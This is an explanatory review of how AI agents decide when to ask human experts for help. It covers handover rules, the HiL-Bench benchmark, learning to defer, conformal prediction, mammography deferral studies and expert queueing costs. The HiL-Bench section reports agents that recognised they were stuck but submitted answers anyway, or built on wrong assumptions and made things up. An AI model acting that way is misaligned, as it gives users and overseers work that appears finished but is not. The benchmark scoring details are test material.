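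Some kinds of help are most useful early in a task. Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points in the run. On one set of tool-using tasks, agents that learned the true goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. The success rate was 50% when agents learned the goal 30% of the way through, and by 70% learning it made no difference. Details about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway. When the researchers let three models decide whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

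For missing information, an agent doesn't have to wait for its confidence to fall, because failed searches are evidence too. Wang and colleagues model an agent that looks for a fact in existing records. If the fact is there with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

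With p and α both at 50%, the chance that a search succeeds is 25% for the first search, 17% after one failure and 10% after two. At some point, asking a question becomes more worthwhile than searching again.

### A rule for when to stop

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the decision to hand over as an optimal-stopping problem. A small "junior" model writes an answer and can pass the task to a larger "senior" model at any step. After each step, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the junior's finished answer will be right.

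The system does not take Bₜ directly from the token probabilities. Developers first run the junior on tasks with known answers and learn how its signals differ between successes and failures. Each new signal eₜ then shifts the odds:

log[Bₜ / (1 − Bₜ)] = log[Bₜ₋₁ / (1 − Bₜ₋₁)] + log[f₁(eₜ) / f₀(eₜ)]

Here f₁ is the probability of that signal in runs that end in success, and f₀ is its probability in runs that end in failure. If the estimate is 60% and the next signal is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the estimate drops to 43%.

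Shaikh's simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. The junior should hand over when

Bₜ < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

where q is the chance that the senior answers correctly, L is the cost of a wrong answer, γ is the cost of a handover, and κ is the cost of each of the T − t steps that remain. Suppose a turbine specialist is right 95% of the time, a consultation costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, and computing costs are negligible. The AI should then refer any case in which its estimate is below 85%.

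This rule ignores a third option, which is to continue for one more step and decide then. The full solution works backwards from the last step and finds the lowest expected cost V for every step and every estimate b:

Vₜ(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[Vₜ₊₁(Bₜ₊₁) | Bₜ = b]}

Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on Bₜ, set separately for each step. The proof assumes that successive signals are independent given the outcome, which is not true of real text.

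Shaikh tested the full solution only in simulation, on 40,000 artificial queries of 40 steps each. The junior was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. The simple rule started with a threshold of 83%, above the junior's initial 60%, so it handed over 62% of queries after a single token. The full solution handed over 40% in total, cost less and was more accurate, at 96.0% against 93.4%. Both accuracies exceed the senior's 90% only because the simulated senior does equally well on easy and hard queries, and Shaikh gives no weight to the excess.

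The one test on real models used a constant threshold instead of the full solution. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters attempted 257 short programming problems, and solved 62.3% and 80.9% of them respectively. With a threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and accuracy reached 74.7%. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller one would have alone, though tokens from the larger model cost more. Letting the smaller model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over took over 40% more tokens for about the same accuracy. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 problems that the smaller one got wrong.

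Choosing when to hand over helped in a second setting too. In *LEASH* (2026), agents that operate a computer hand over to a stronger model when they are uncertain. On the tasks they handed over most often, their success rate was 4.2 percentage points higher, at 15% lower cost, than that of a version that handed over at shuffled times.

No threshold can compensate for a junior that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though the junior needed more help. The rule is also harder to apply to human experts, because γ is fixed in Shaikh's model, whereas the burden of consulting a person depends on who else is waiting.

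### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, directly tests whether agents notice that they need to ask. The researchers chose 300 tasks that leading models could already do, 150 in software engineering and 150 that require a database query in the language SQL. Annotators then added three to five "blockers" to each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct solution and that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing.

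Missing information makes up 42% of the blockers. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names southern ones. The researchers kept a task only if reference models almost always failed it without help and at least one usually succeeded when given the answers to all the blockers.

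Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the SQL blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions. Checking a request for gaps before the agent starts would therefore miss most blockers.

The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. Behind it, another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares the question with the list of blockers. It returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The main measure of asking is Ask-F1:

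Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table below gives the April 2026 results for three of the four models. The two columns after the task type give pass@3, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts.

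| Model | Tasks | Full information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
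| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% partly reflects the all-or-nothing scoring, which can give a very low score to an agent that is moderately good at noticing gaps. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers finds all four only 14% of the time, if the chances are independent. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once on a little over a third of tasks, close to Opus's result.

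The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and instead built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, like the coding agents that Chen and colleagues studied. When Claude could use ask_human, this accounted for 40% of the SQL failures in which it pursued the wrong objective or made something up, of which there were only 20.

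An agent also has to judge which missing facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and hid some facts that would change the best plan and some similarly worded facts that would not. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. A scarce expert answering the models' questions would have spent much of their time on details that had no effect on the plan.

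### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind.

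Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software, and that pass rates also rose. The version trained only on SQL also asked better questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than which SQL terms tend to be vague.

However, these rewards suit situations where the person answering questions has plenty of time. Even without the final bonus, asking a question increases the reward on average if the question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. Every training task also contained at least three blockers, so the model never trained on a task that required no questions. An organisation with few experts would need to penalise irrelevant questions more heavily and include tasks without blockers, or learn its referral rule from the experts'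 feedback.

Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training helped models recover 38 to 58 percentage points more of the details hidden from them, but they still stopped asking too soon when they could choose how many questions to ask.

Instructions are a simpler option, but their effect depends on the product. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) added instructions and a custom question tool to commercial coding agents. Pass@3 on HiL-Bench tasks rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Codex responded strongly to being told it must ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. Under that rule, a busy expert would receive some questions the agent could have answered itself.

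### Scores near 80

Agents had improved greatly by December 2026, when Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The scores are unlabelled, but they are almost certainly pass@3. GPT-5.4's score of 9.67 is close to its combined pass@3 of 9% in the original paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. Most of the scores also correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, as a pass rate would.

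Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the list but had a combined pass@3 of 24% in the paper, so the test conditions seem to have changed since April. Comparisons within the list are safer, and its best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. A gap remains between doing a task and noticing what is missing from it. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.00 on HiL-Bench but 99.40 on Scale Labs' ranking for SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of ordinary software tasks. The rankings differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so the difference in scores is only a rough guide.

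A high score on HiL-Bench does not show that an agent would make good use of scarce experts. The benchmark's "human" is a language model that answers immediately, for as long as the agent keeps asking, and its answers about blockers are always correct. Pass@3 does not penalise questions, so an agent can improve its score by asking more. Ask-F1 penalises wasted questions, but by the same amount whether the expert is idle or has 60 cases waiting. The researchers chose tasks that models could do with full information, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent recognises tasks beyond its ability.

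Real people are also sometimes away. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests models as long-term personal assistants, a Gemini agent working for a food business noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask its contact about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. The agent never returned to the question, although the deadline was not until day 22.

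## Deciding whether the expert should get the case

A sign that a case is hard does not settle whether an expert should get it, because experts cost money and also make mistakes. The AI should refer a case when the expected cost of its own error is higher than the cost of the expert's time plus the expected cost of the expert's error:

pL > c + eL, or equivalently p > e + c/L

Here p is the AI's chance of being wrong, e is the expert's, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of a consultation. Suppose a wrong diagnosis on the wind farm costs 3,000, a consultation costs 60 and the expert errs 5% of the time. Referring an alarm then costs 60 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 210 on average, so the AI should refer any alarm it has more than a 7% chance of getting wrong. Shaikh's simpler rule for two language models takes the same form when computing costs are negligible.

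Five of those seven percentage points come from the specialist's errors and two from the fee. Free consultations would lower the threshold to 5%, but a specialist who erred 20% of the time would raise it to 22%. The cost c includes more than wages, and it rises when other cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models with congested experts.

The harm an error does can depend on what the AI answered. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares an AI system with an emergency physician on chest X-rays, points out that missing a collapsed lung is much riskier than an unnecessary second look. On the wind farm, dismissing a failing gearbox as a loose sensor might cost 30,000, while stopping a healthy turbine might cost 600. The threshold would be 5.2% when the AI's answer is "loose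 sensor" and 15% when it is "failing gearbox".

### The reject option

The cost rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer, and returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In Chow's rule, a rejection has a fixed cost, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. If that fraction is 0.2, a machine given a yes-or-no question answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the machine only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on.

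With the fraction set to 210/3,000, Chow's rule gives the 7% threshold. But using a fixed cost means assuming that the expert is equally reliable on every case.

Chow's rule also suits ambiguous cases better than novel ones, for which the model's probabilities may be meaningless. A filter that checks cases before they reach the model, like the check on gearbox model numbers, can catch some of the novel ones. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that such a filter is easy to add to an existing system and makes the reason for a rejection clear, but cannot learn from the model's mistakes. The wind farm could run the filter first and apply the cost rule to the alarms that pass.

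### Choosing a coverage instead of a price

Organisations often cannot quantify the harm from an error, but they know how many cases their experts can take. In selective prediction, the system ranks cases by a confidence score and answers only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and should lower the error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage.

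The table gives a few points on such a curve for the wind farm's 1,000 daily alarms, 20 of which the AI would get wrong. The "plausible" ranking is invented.

| Alarms referred | Coverage | Errors left, perfect ranking | Errors left, plausible ranking | Error rate, plausible ranking | Error rate, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 98% | 0 | 12 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
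| 60 | 94% | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 0 | 2 | 0.25% | 2.0% |

The curve also shows when further referrals stop being worthwhile. Going from 20 referrals to 60 catches seven more errors, which is 17.5% of the 40 extra alarms and well above the 7% threshold. Going from 60 to 200 catches only three more errors in 140 alarms, or about 2%. At the prices above, those 140 consultations would cost more than they saved, even if the specialists had time for them.

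Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, rescales this area so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and random rejection scores 1. Like AUROC, this score is convenient for comparing methods but includes performance at thresholds that the wind farm could never use.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real systems fall short of the perfect ranking. Some cases are inherently unpredictable, and some models are too weak for the task. The score may also put cases in the wrong order, the test sample may be too small, or the data may have shifted. As with the estimates of success on programming tasks, rescaling the scores does little to improve the ranking, but scores that draw on richer features or several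 models can improve it. The cost rule still needs calibrated probabilities, or its 7% threshold will be in the wrong place.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores what the expert is good at. Suppose the AI gets 10% of electrical alarms and 8% of gearbox alarms wrong, while the specialist gets 12% of the electrical ones and 1% of the gearbox ones wrong. With 100 alarms of each kind and the same prices as before, the costs are:

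| Alarms referred | AI's errors | Specialist's errors | Consultations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 0 | 54,000 |
| Electrical only | 8 | 12 | 100 | 66,000 |
| Both kinds | 0 | 13 | 200 | 51,000 |
| Gearbox only | 10 | 1 | 100 | 39,000 |

Referring only the gearbox alarms is cheapest, but no threshold on the AI's confidence can do this. The AI is less sure about the electrical alarms, so any threshold that refers the gearbox alarms also refers the electrical ones. Real AI systems and experts can also have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis.

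Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the expert's past decisions to train the referral rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave it a form that later work still builds on. They train a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which is 1 if the expert should decide and 0 otherwise. With y as the true answer and m as the expert's, the joint loss is the error rate of the whole team:

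E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The best rule is to refer a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the AI's best answer.

Training the two parts together can also make the team more accurate. Suppose a model is too simple to learn all the fault types and the expert already handles gearbox faults perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the types and may do badly on all of them. Joint training lets it ignore gearbox faults and learn the others properly. In a simulation of this kind, joint training made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the model separately and comparing its confidence with the expert's. The gain appeared only with a setting that stopped the model from learning from cases the expert got right.

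The joint loss counts mistakes, so it changes in jumps and standard training methods cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers, so that its output q assigns a probability to each answer and to deferring. The loss on one example is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

Each training example raises the probability of the true answer, and if the expert got that example right, it also raises the probability of "defer". The surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the best referral rule. If the model's best diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right and the specialist has a 95% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.80/(1 + 0.95) = 41% for the diagnosis and 0.95/(1 + 0.95) = 49% for "defer", so the system refers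 the alarm.

This basic version treats the expert's time as free, and one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments shows the effect. On photographs labelled by ordinary people, their method reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares separately trained confidence scores. But it referred 48% of the images, while the other method referred 21%, so each extra correct answer took about 23 extra consultations. At 60 each, those consultations would still cost less than an error on the wind farm, but the two specialists could not handle that many. A charge for each consultation is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of referring a case at β, plus α if the expert is wrong. Here β would be 60 and α would be 3,000.

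A team of a classifier and an expert can also be less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested such a team on moderating tweets, using a simulated expert, and compared how often it wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier, 3 for the expert, and 45 for the team when it chose between them by comparing confidence scores. An organisation therefore needs to check the whole system's errors for each group.

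### A medical test

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, applies these ideas to medical screening. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, preprint) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. Hospitals often cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic AI, so CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged and reads only its confidence score. It uses past scores, clinicians' decisions and confirmed diagnoses to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score, and defers in the ranges where the clinicians are. It smooths these estimates so that a few cancer cases do not determine the rule.

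The main test used archived mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally check each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
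| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, a somewhat larger reduction than the specificities in the table imply.

Deferral does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka. It improved specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but gave no gain for the two strongest. To see whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral ranges and trained the rule on the test cases, which would normally invalidate the test. Even then, it hardly improved on the two systems. This result applies only to rules based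 on the confidence score, so other information about the case might still help. An organisation can run the same check on its own records before building a referral system.

All these workflows were simulations based on decisions that clinicians had already made. A German study later tested a related design, called decision referral, in live screening. The AI tags clearly normal mammograms, alerts radiologists if they judge a highly suspicious one to be normal, and leaves the rest to their judgement. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use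 the AI, so the study was not a randomised trial. They still read every mammogram, including the 57% that the AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, 20 women whose mammograms had this tag turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

In the Netherlands, Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a version in which the AI decides alone when it is certain that a woman should or should not be recalled. On archived mammograms, it settled 38% of cases without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Radiologists would still have read the other 62%. The liver system did more to relieve scarce experts, reducing the need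 for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar cases

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, bounds the error rate without assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. The system gives a list of possible answers that is long enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

Suppose the wind farm wants the right diagnosis on the list for at least 99% of alarms. Its engineers take 999 past alarms with confirmed diagnoses that were not used for training. They score each alarm as one minus the probability the AI gave the correct diagnosis, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th. If that score is 0.90, the AI lists every diagnosis it considers at least 10% likely for each new alarm. If a new alarm comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take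 any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list.

The AI can then settle each alarm whose list contains exactly one diagnosis and refer the others. On average, it will wrongly settle at most 1% of all alarms, or ten a day. However, the method does not limit how many alarms the AI refers. A weak model will produce many long lists and could overwhelm the specialists.

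The guarantee is also an average over all alarms. If alarms from an unusual type of turbine make up less than 1% of the total, the AI could get every one of them wrong and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee doesn't cover the new gearbox, because none of the 999 past alarms came from one. When the AI gives "loose sensor" a 97% probability, the list contains only that diagnosis, so the AI settles the alarm without the expert. Weighted versions of the method can correct for some shifts that engineers can measure, but not for a fault with no past examples.

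Any threshold that developers set on past data may be wrong for later cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care at two London screening services, with a threshold based on data from 2016. In 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the old threshold produced too many recalls. After about two weeks, the researchers changed it, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The excess recalls made this error easy to notice, unlike an error that lets novel cases through.

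### When nobody knows how good the expert is

The cost rule and learning to defer both require the expert's error rate, ideally for each kind of case. This rate is hard to estimate for a specialist who sees few cases. Suppose the wind farm has checked 40 of a specialist's diagnoses and found two wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the referral threshold could be anywhere from 2.6% to 19%. The AI should still refer alarms where its own chance of error is above 19% and settle those where it is below 2.6%, so the uncertainty affects only the alarms in between. But the specialist has no record at all with the new gearbox, and 40 diagnoses of other faults may be little evidence of how accurately they would diagnose it.

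Much of the theory leaves this problem out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that training examples come with the experts' answers, and states that missing answers, changing experts and limited availability would need a different model. Mozannar and Sontag's early tests used simulated experts, and Sontag told MIT News that the system would need some training on each new expert's strengths and weaknesses (*An automated health care system that understands when to step in*).

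Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to shorten that training. Their model compares a few of an expert's past answers with the correct ones and predicts which other cases the expert would get right. The researchers then train the referral rule using these predictions in place of the missing answers. On small photographs in ten classes, the classifier alone was 76% accurate and the experts averaged 82%. With 100 labelled answers per expert, the classifier and experts together reached 89%, and even 50 answers closed most of the gap to a system trained on all the experts' answers. The method also worked for experts who were not included in training.

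The ten experts were simulated, however, and each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. The method needs this consistency, and Ramgolam and colleagues report that a few erratic answers in the initial set can do disproportionate harm. Fifty answers also means five for each class, and if a fault occurs twice a year, collecting five would take two and a half years. Referring cases to experts without knowing their weaknesses can be less accurate than never referring any. With experts who knew only two of the ten classes, the team was up to 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone, and methods that did not distinguish between experts lost about 12 points.

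Even a good estimate of an expert's accuracy can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of normal mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's system includes a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network learns how an expert's accuracy typically changes over a session and also receives the results of the expert's recent decisions.

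The team's accuracy on photographs was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. The experts in this test were simulated, with their accuracy modelled on that of three real annotators. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. In a simulation of chest X-ray diagnosis over a working week, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

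Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback on the photographs reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added no more than 0.58 points during a temporary drop in accuracy. A hospital could learn such a pattern from thousands of readings, but a specialist who receives three referrals a week provides too little data.

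The system also learns about the expert only from the cases it refers. If it stops sending gearbox alarms to a specialist after two mistakes, it gets no evidence that the specialist has since improved. It would be just as slow to notice that a specialist's skills had faded from lack of practice. Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to get feedback, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that keep learning while the experts change. Each test case takes a scarce specialist's time from an alarm that may need it more, and it provides feedback only if somebody later confirms the right diagnosis.

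## Sharing a few experts among many requests

The 7% threshold on the wind farm is based on a fixed cost of 60 per consultation. That cost is about right when a specialist is free, but the true cost can be many times higher when 20 alarms are already waiting.

### Why waits grow sharply near full use

The two turbine specialists can resolve eight cases an hour between them. The standard model of such a team assumes that referrals arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies at random around an average (here 15 minutes), and that they all wait in one queue. If utilisation r is the number of referrals per hour divided by eight, then

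chance of having to wait = 2r² / (1 + r)

mean wait in hours = chance of having to wait / (8 − referrals per hour)

The divisor in the second formula is the team's spare capacity per hour.

| Referrals per hour | Referrals per day | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 | 31% | 15% | 2 minutes |
| 4.7 | 38 | 59% | 43% | 8 minutes |
| 6.4 | 51 | 80% | 71% | 27 minutes |
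| 7.2 | 58 | 90% | 85% | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 7.6 | 61 | 95% | 93% | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| more than 8 | more than 64 | over 100% | | the backlog never clears |

Going from 4.7 referrals an hour to 7.6 adds 62% to the work but makes the wait nearly 18 times as long, mostly because spare capacity falls from 3.3 cases an hour to 0.4. Some alarms wait even when the specialists are idle for much of the day, because random arrivals bunch together. Specialists can't use a free quarter of an hour in the morning to handle three alarms that arrive at once in the afternoon.

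These waits are long-run averages that count only working hours and assume unfinished cases carry over to the next morning. At 7.6 referrals an hour, a queue that starts empty takes weeks to reach its average wait of 2 hours 19 minutes, so a trial of a few days would underestimate the wait.

Waiting times depend on variability as well as volume. Under John Kingman's 1961 approximation, the average wait near full use would roughly halve if every case took exactly 15 minutes. If instead the gaps between alarms varied twice as much as they do when alarms arrive at random, the average wait would be about two and a half times as long.

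Sharing a queue shortens waits. At 4.7 referrals an hour, the mean wait for two specialists would be eight minutes with a shared queue and 21 minutes with separate queues, because one specialist could be idle while referrals waited for the other. Larger teams gain more from sharing. With seventy specialists working at 95% of capacity, a 15-minute case would wait about two and a half minutes on average, so a small team needs proportionately more slack than a large one.

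### Charging a referral for the delay it causes

The same formulas show how much an extra referral delays the other alarms. At 4.7 referrals an hour, one more adds about 32 minutes to the total wait across all alarms. At 7.6 an hour, it adds about 50 hours, only 2 hours 19 minutes of which is the extra alarm's own wait.

Suppose each hour that an alarm waits costs 11 and a wrong diagnosis costs 3,000. An extra referral then costs about 66 at the lower load and about 600 at the higher one. Because the specialist still errs 5% of the time, the AI's chance of error must exceed about 7% to justify a referral at the lower load, and 25% at the higher one (0.05 + 600/3,000). If the AI has a 15% chance of getting an alarm wrong, it should refer the alarm at the lower load but settle it at the higher one.

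These figures describe an average day, whereas a referral rule can use the number of cases waiting at that moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues worked out the best such rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, for a language model that shares a queue of experts. The system should refer a question when

L(1 − h) > M(b)

Here h is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, L is the cost of a wrong answer and b is the number of cases waiting. M(b) is the marginal cost of a referral, which includes the review itself and the expected rise in all later costs from adding a case to the queue. As the queue grows, M(b) rises and the model has to settle more questions alone. The researchers assume that the experts are always right. If an expert can be wrong, the right-hand side must also include the expected cost of the expert's error.

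*Queue & AI* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which checking more of the AI's work lengthens the queue, and a longer queue means each further check adds more delay. The amount of checking and the length of the queue therefore settle at levels that depend on each other. An organisation that sets its threshold for checking based on current waits will need to adjust it once the new threshold has changed those waits.

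A system that uses conformal prediction can refer fewer cases by relaxing its guarantee. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes raising the permitted error rate when referrals would exceed what the reviewers can handle. On the wind farm, the AI's lists of possible diagnoses might include the right one for 99% of alarms on a normal day but only 98% on a busy one. The specialists can then keep up, but the AI settles more alarms wrongly.

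### Learning only from the cases that experts see

The queue-aware rule depends on how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence, and the evidence about that accuracy is incomplete. Nobody checks the AI's answer when it settles an alarm alone, and when it refers one, the right answer arrives only after the case has reached the front of the queue. Saketos and colleagues call this feedback selective and delayed.

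Selective feedback can prevent a system that acts on its best current estimate from correcting that estimate. Suppose the turbine AI refers the first three alarms of a certain kind, and the specialists confirm its diagnosis each time. Its estimated accuracy is now 100%, so it stops referring alarms of that kind. If its true accuracy is 70%, it will keep making mistakes that nobody reports.

The method Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. This is the lowest accuracy still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, and it starts at zero. When experts have confirmed all n answers at some level of confidence, the estimate is

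(T log T)^(−1/n)

where T is the number of decisions the system will make in total. For 100,000 alarms, which is 100 days on the wind farm, three confirmed answers out of three give an estimate of 1%, and 200 out of 200 give 93%. The system therefore keeps referring a kind of alarm until it has good evidence that it can manage alone, but it slows down when the queue is long.

This caution takes a lot of expert time. Reaching 93% accuracy, which corresponds to the 7% threshold, takes at least 193 reviews. That is about three full days of work for both specialists, and it covers only one level of confidence. A variant called KL-PBD+ uses a smaller safety margin.

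The researchers tested these rules on three sets of questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exams. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as the confidence score. Everything except the models' answers was simulated. One question arrived at every step, and the experts were always right and had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each step. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a consultation and 0.03 for each step of waiting.

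The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-4B, on 100,000 medical questions. Extra cost is the cost above that of the best possible rule, which knows the model's true accuracy from the start.

| Estimate of the model's accuracy | Considers the queue | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, smaller margin (KL-PBD+) | yes | 40 |
| Pessimistic (KL-PBD) | yes | 100 |
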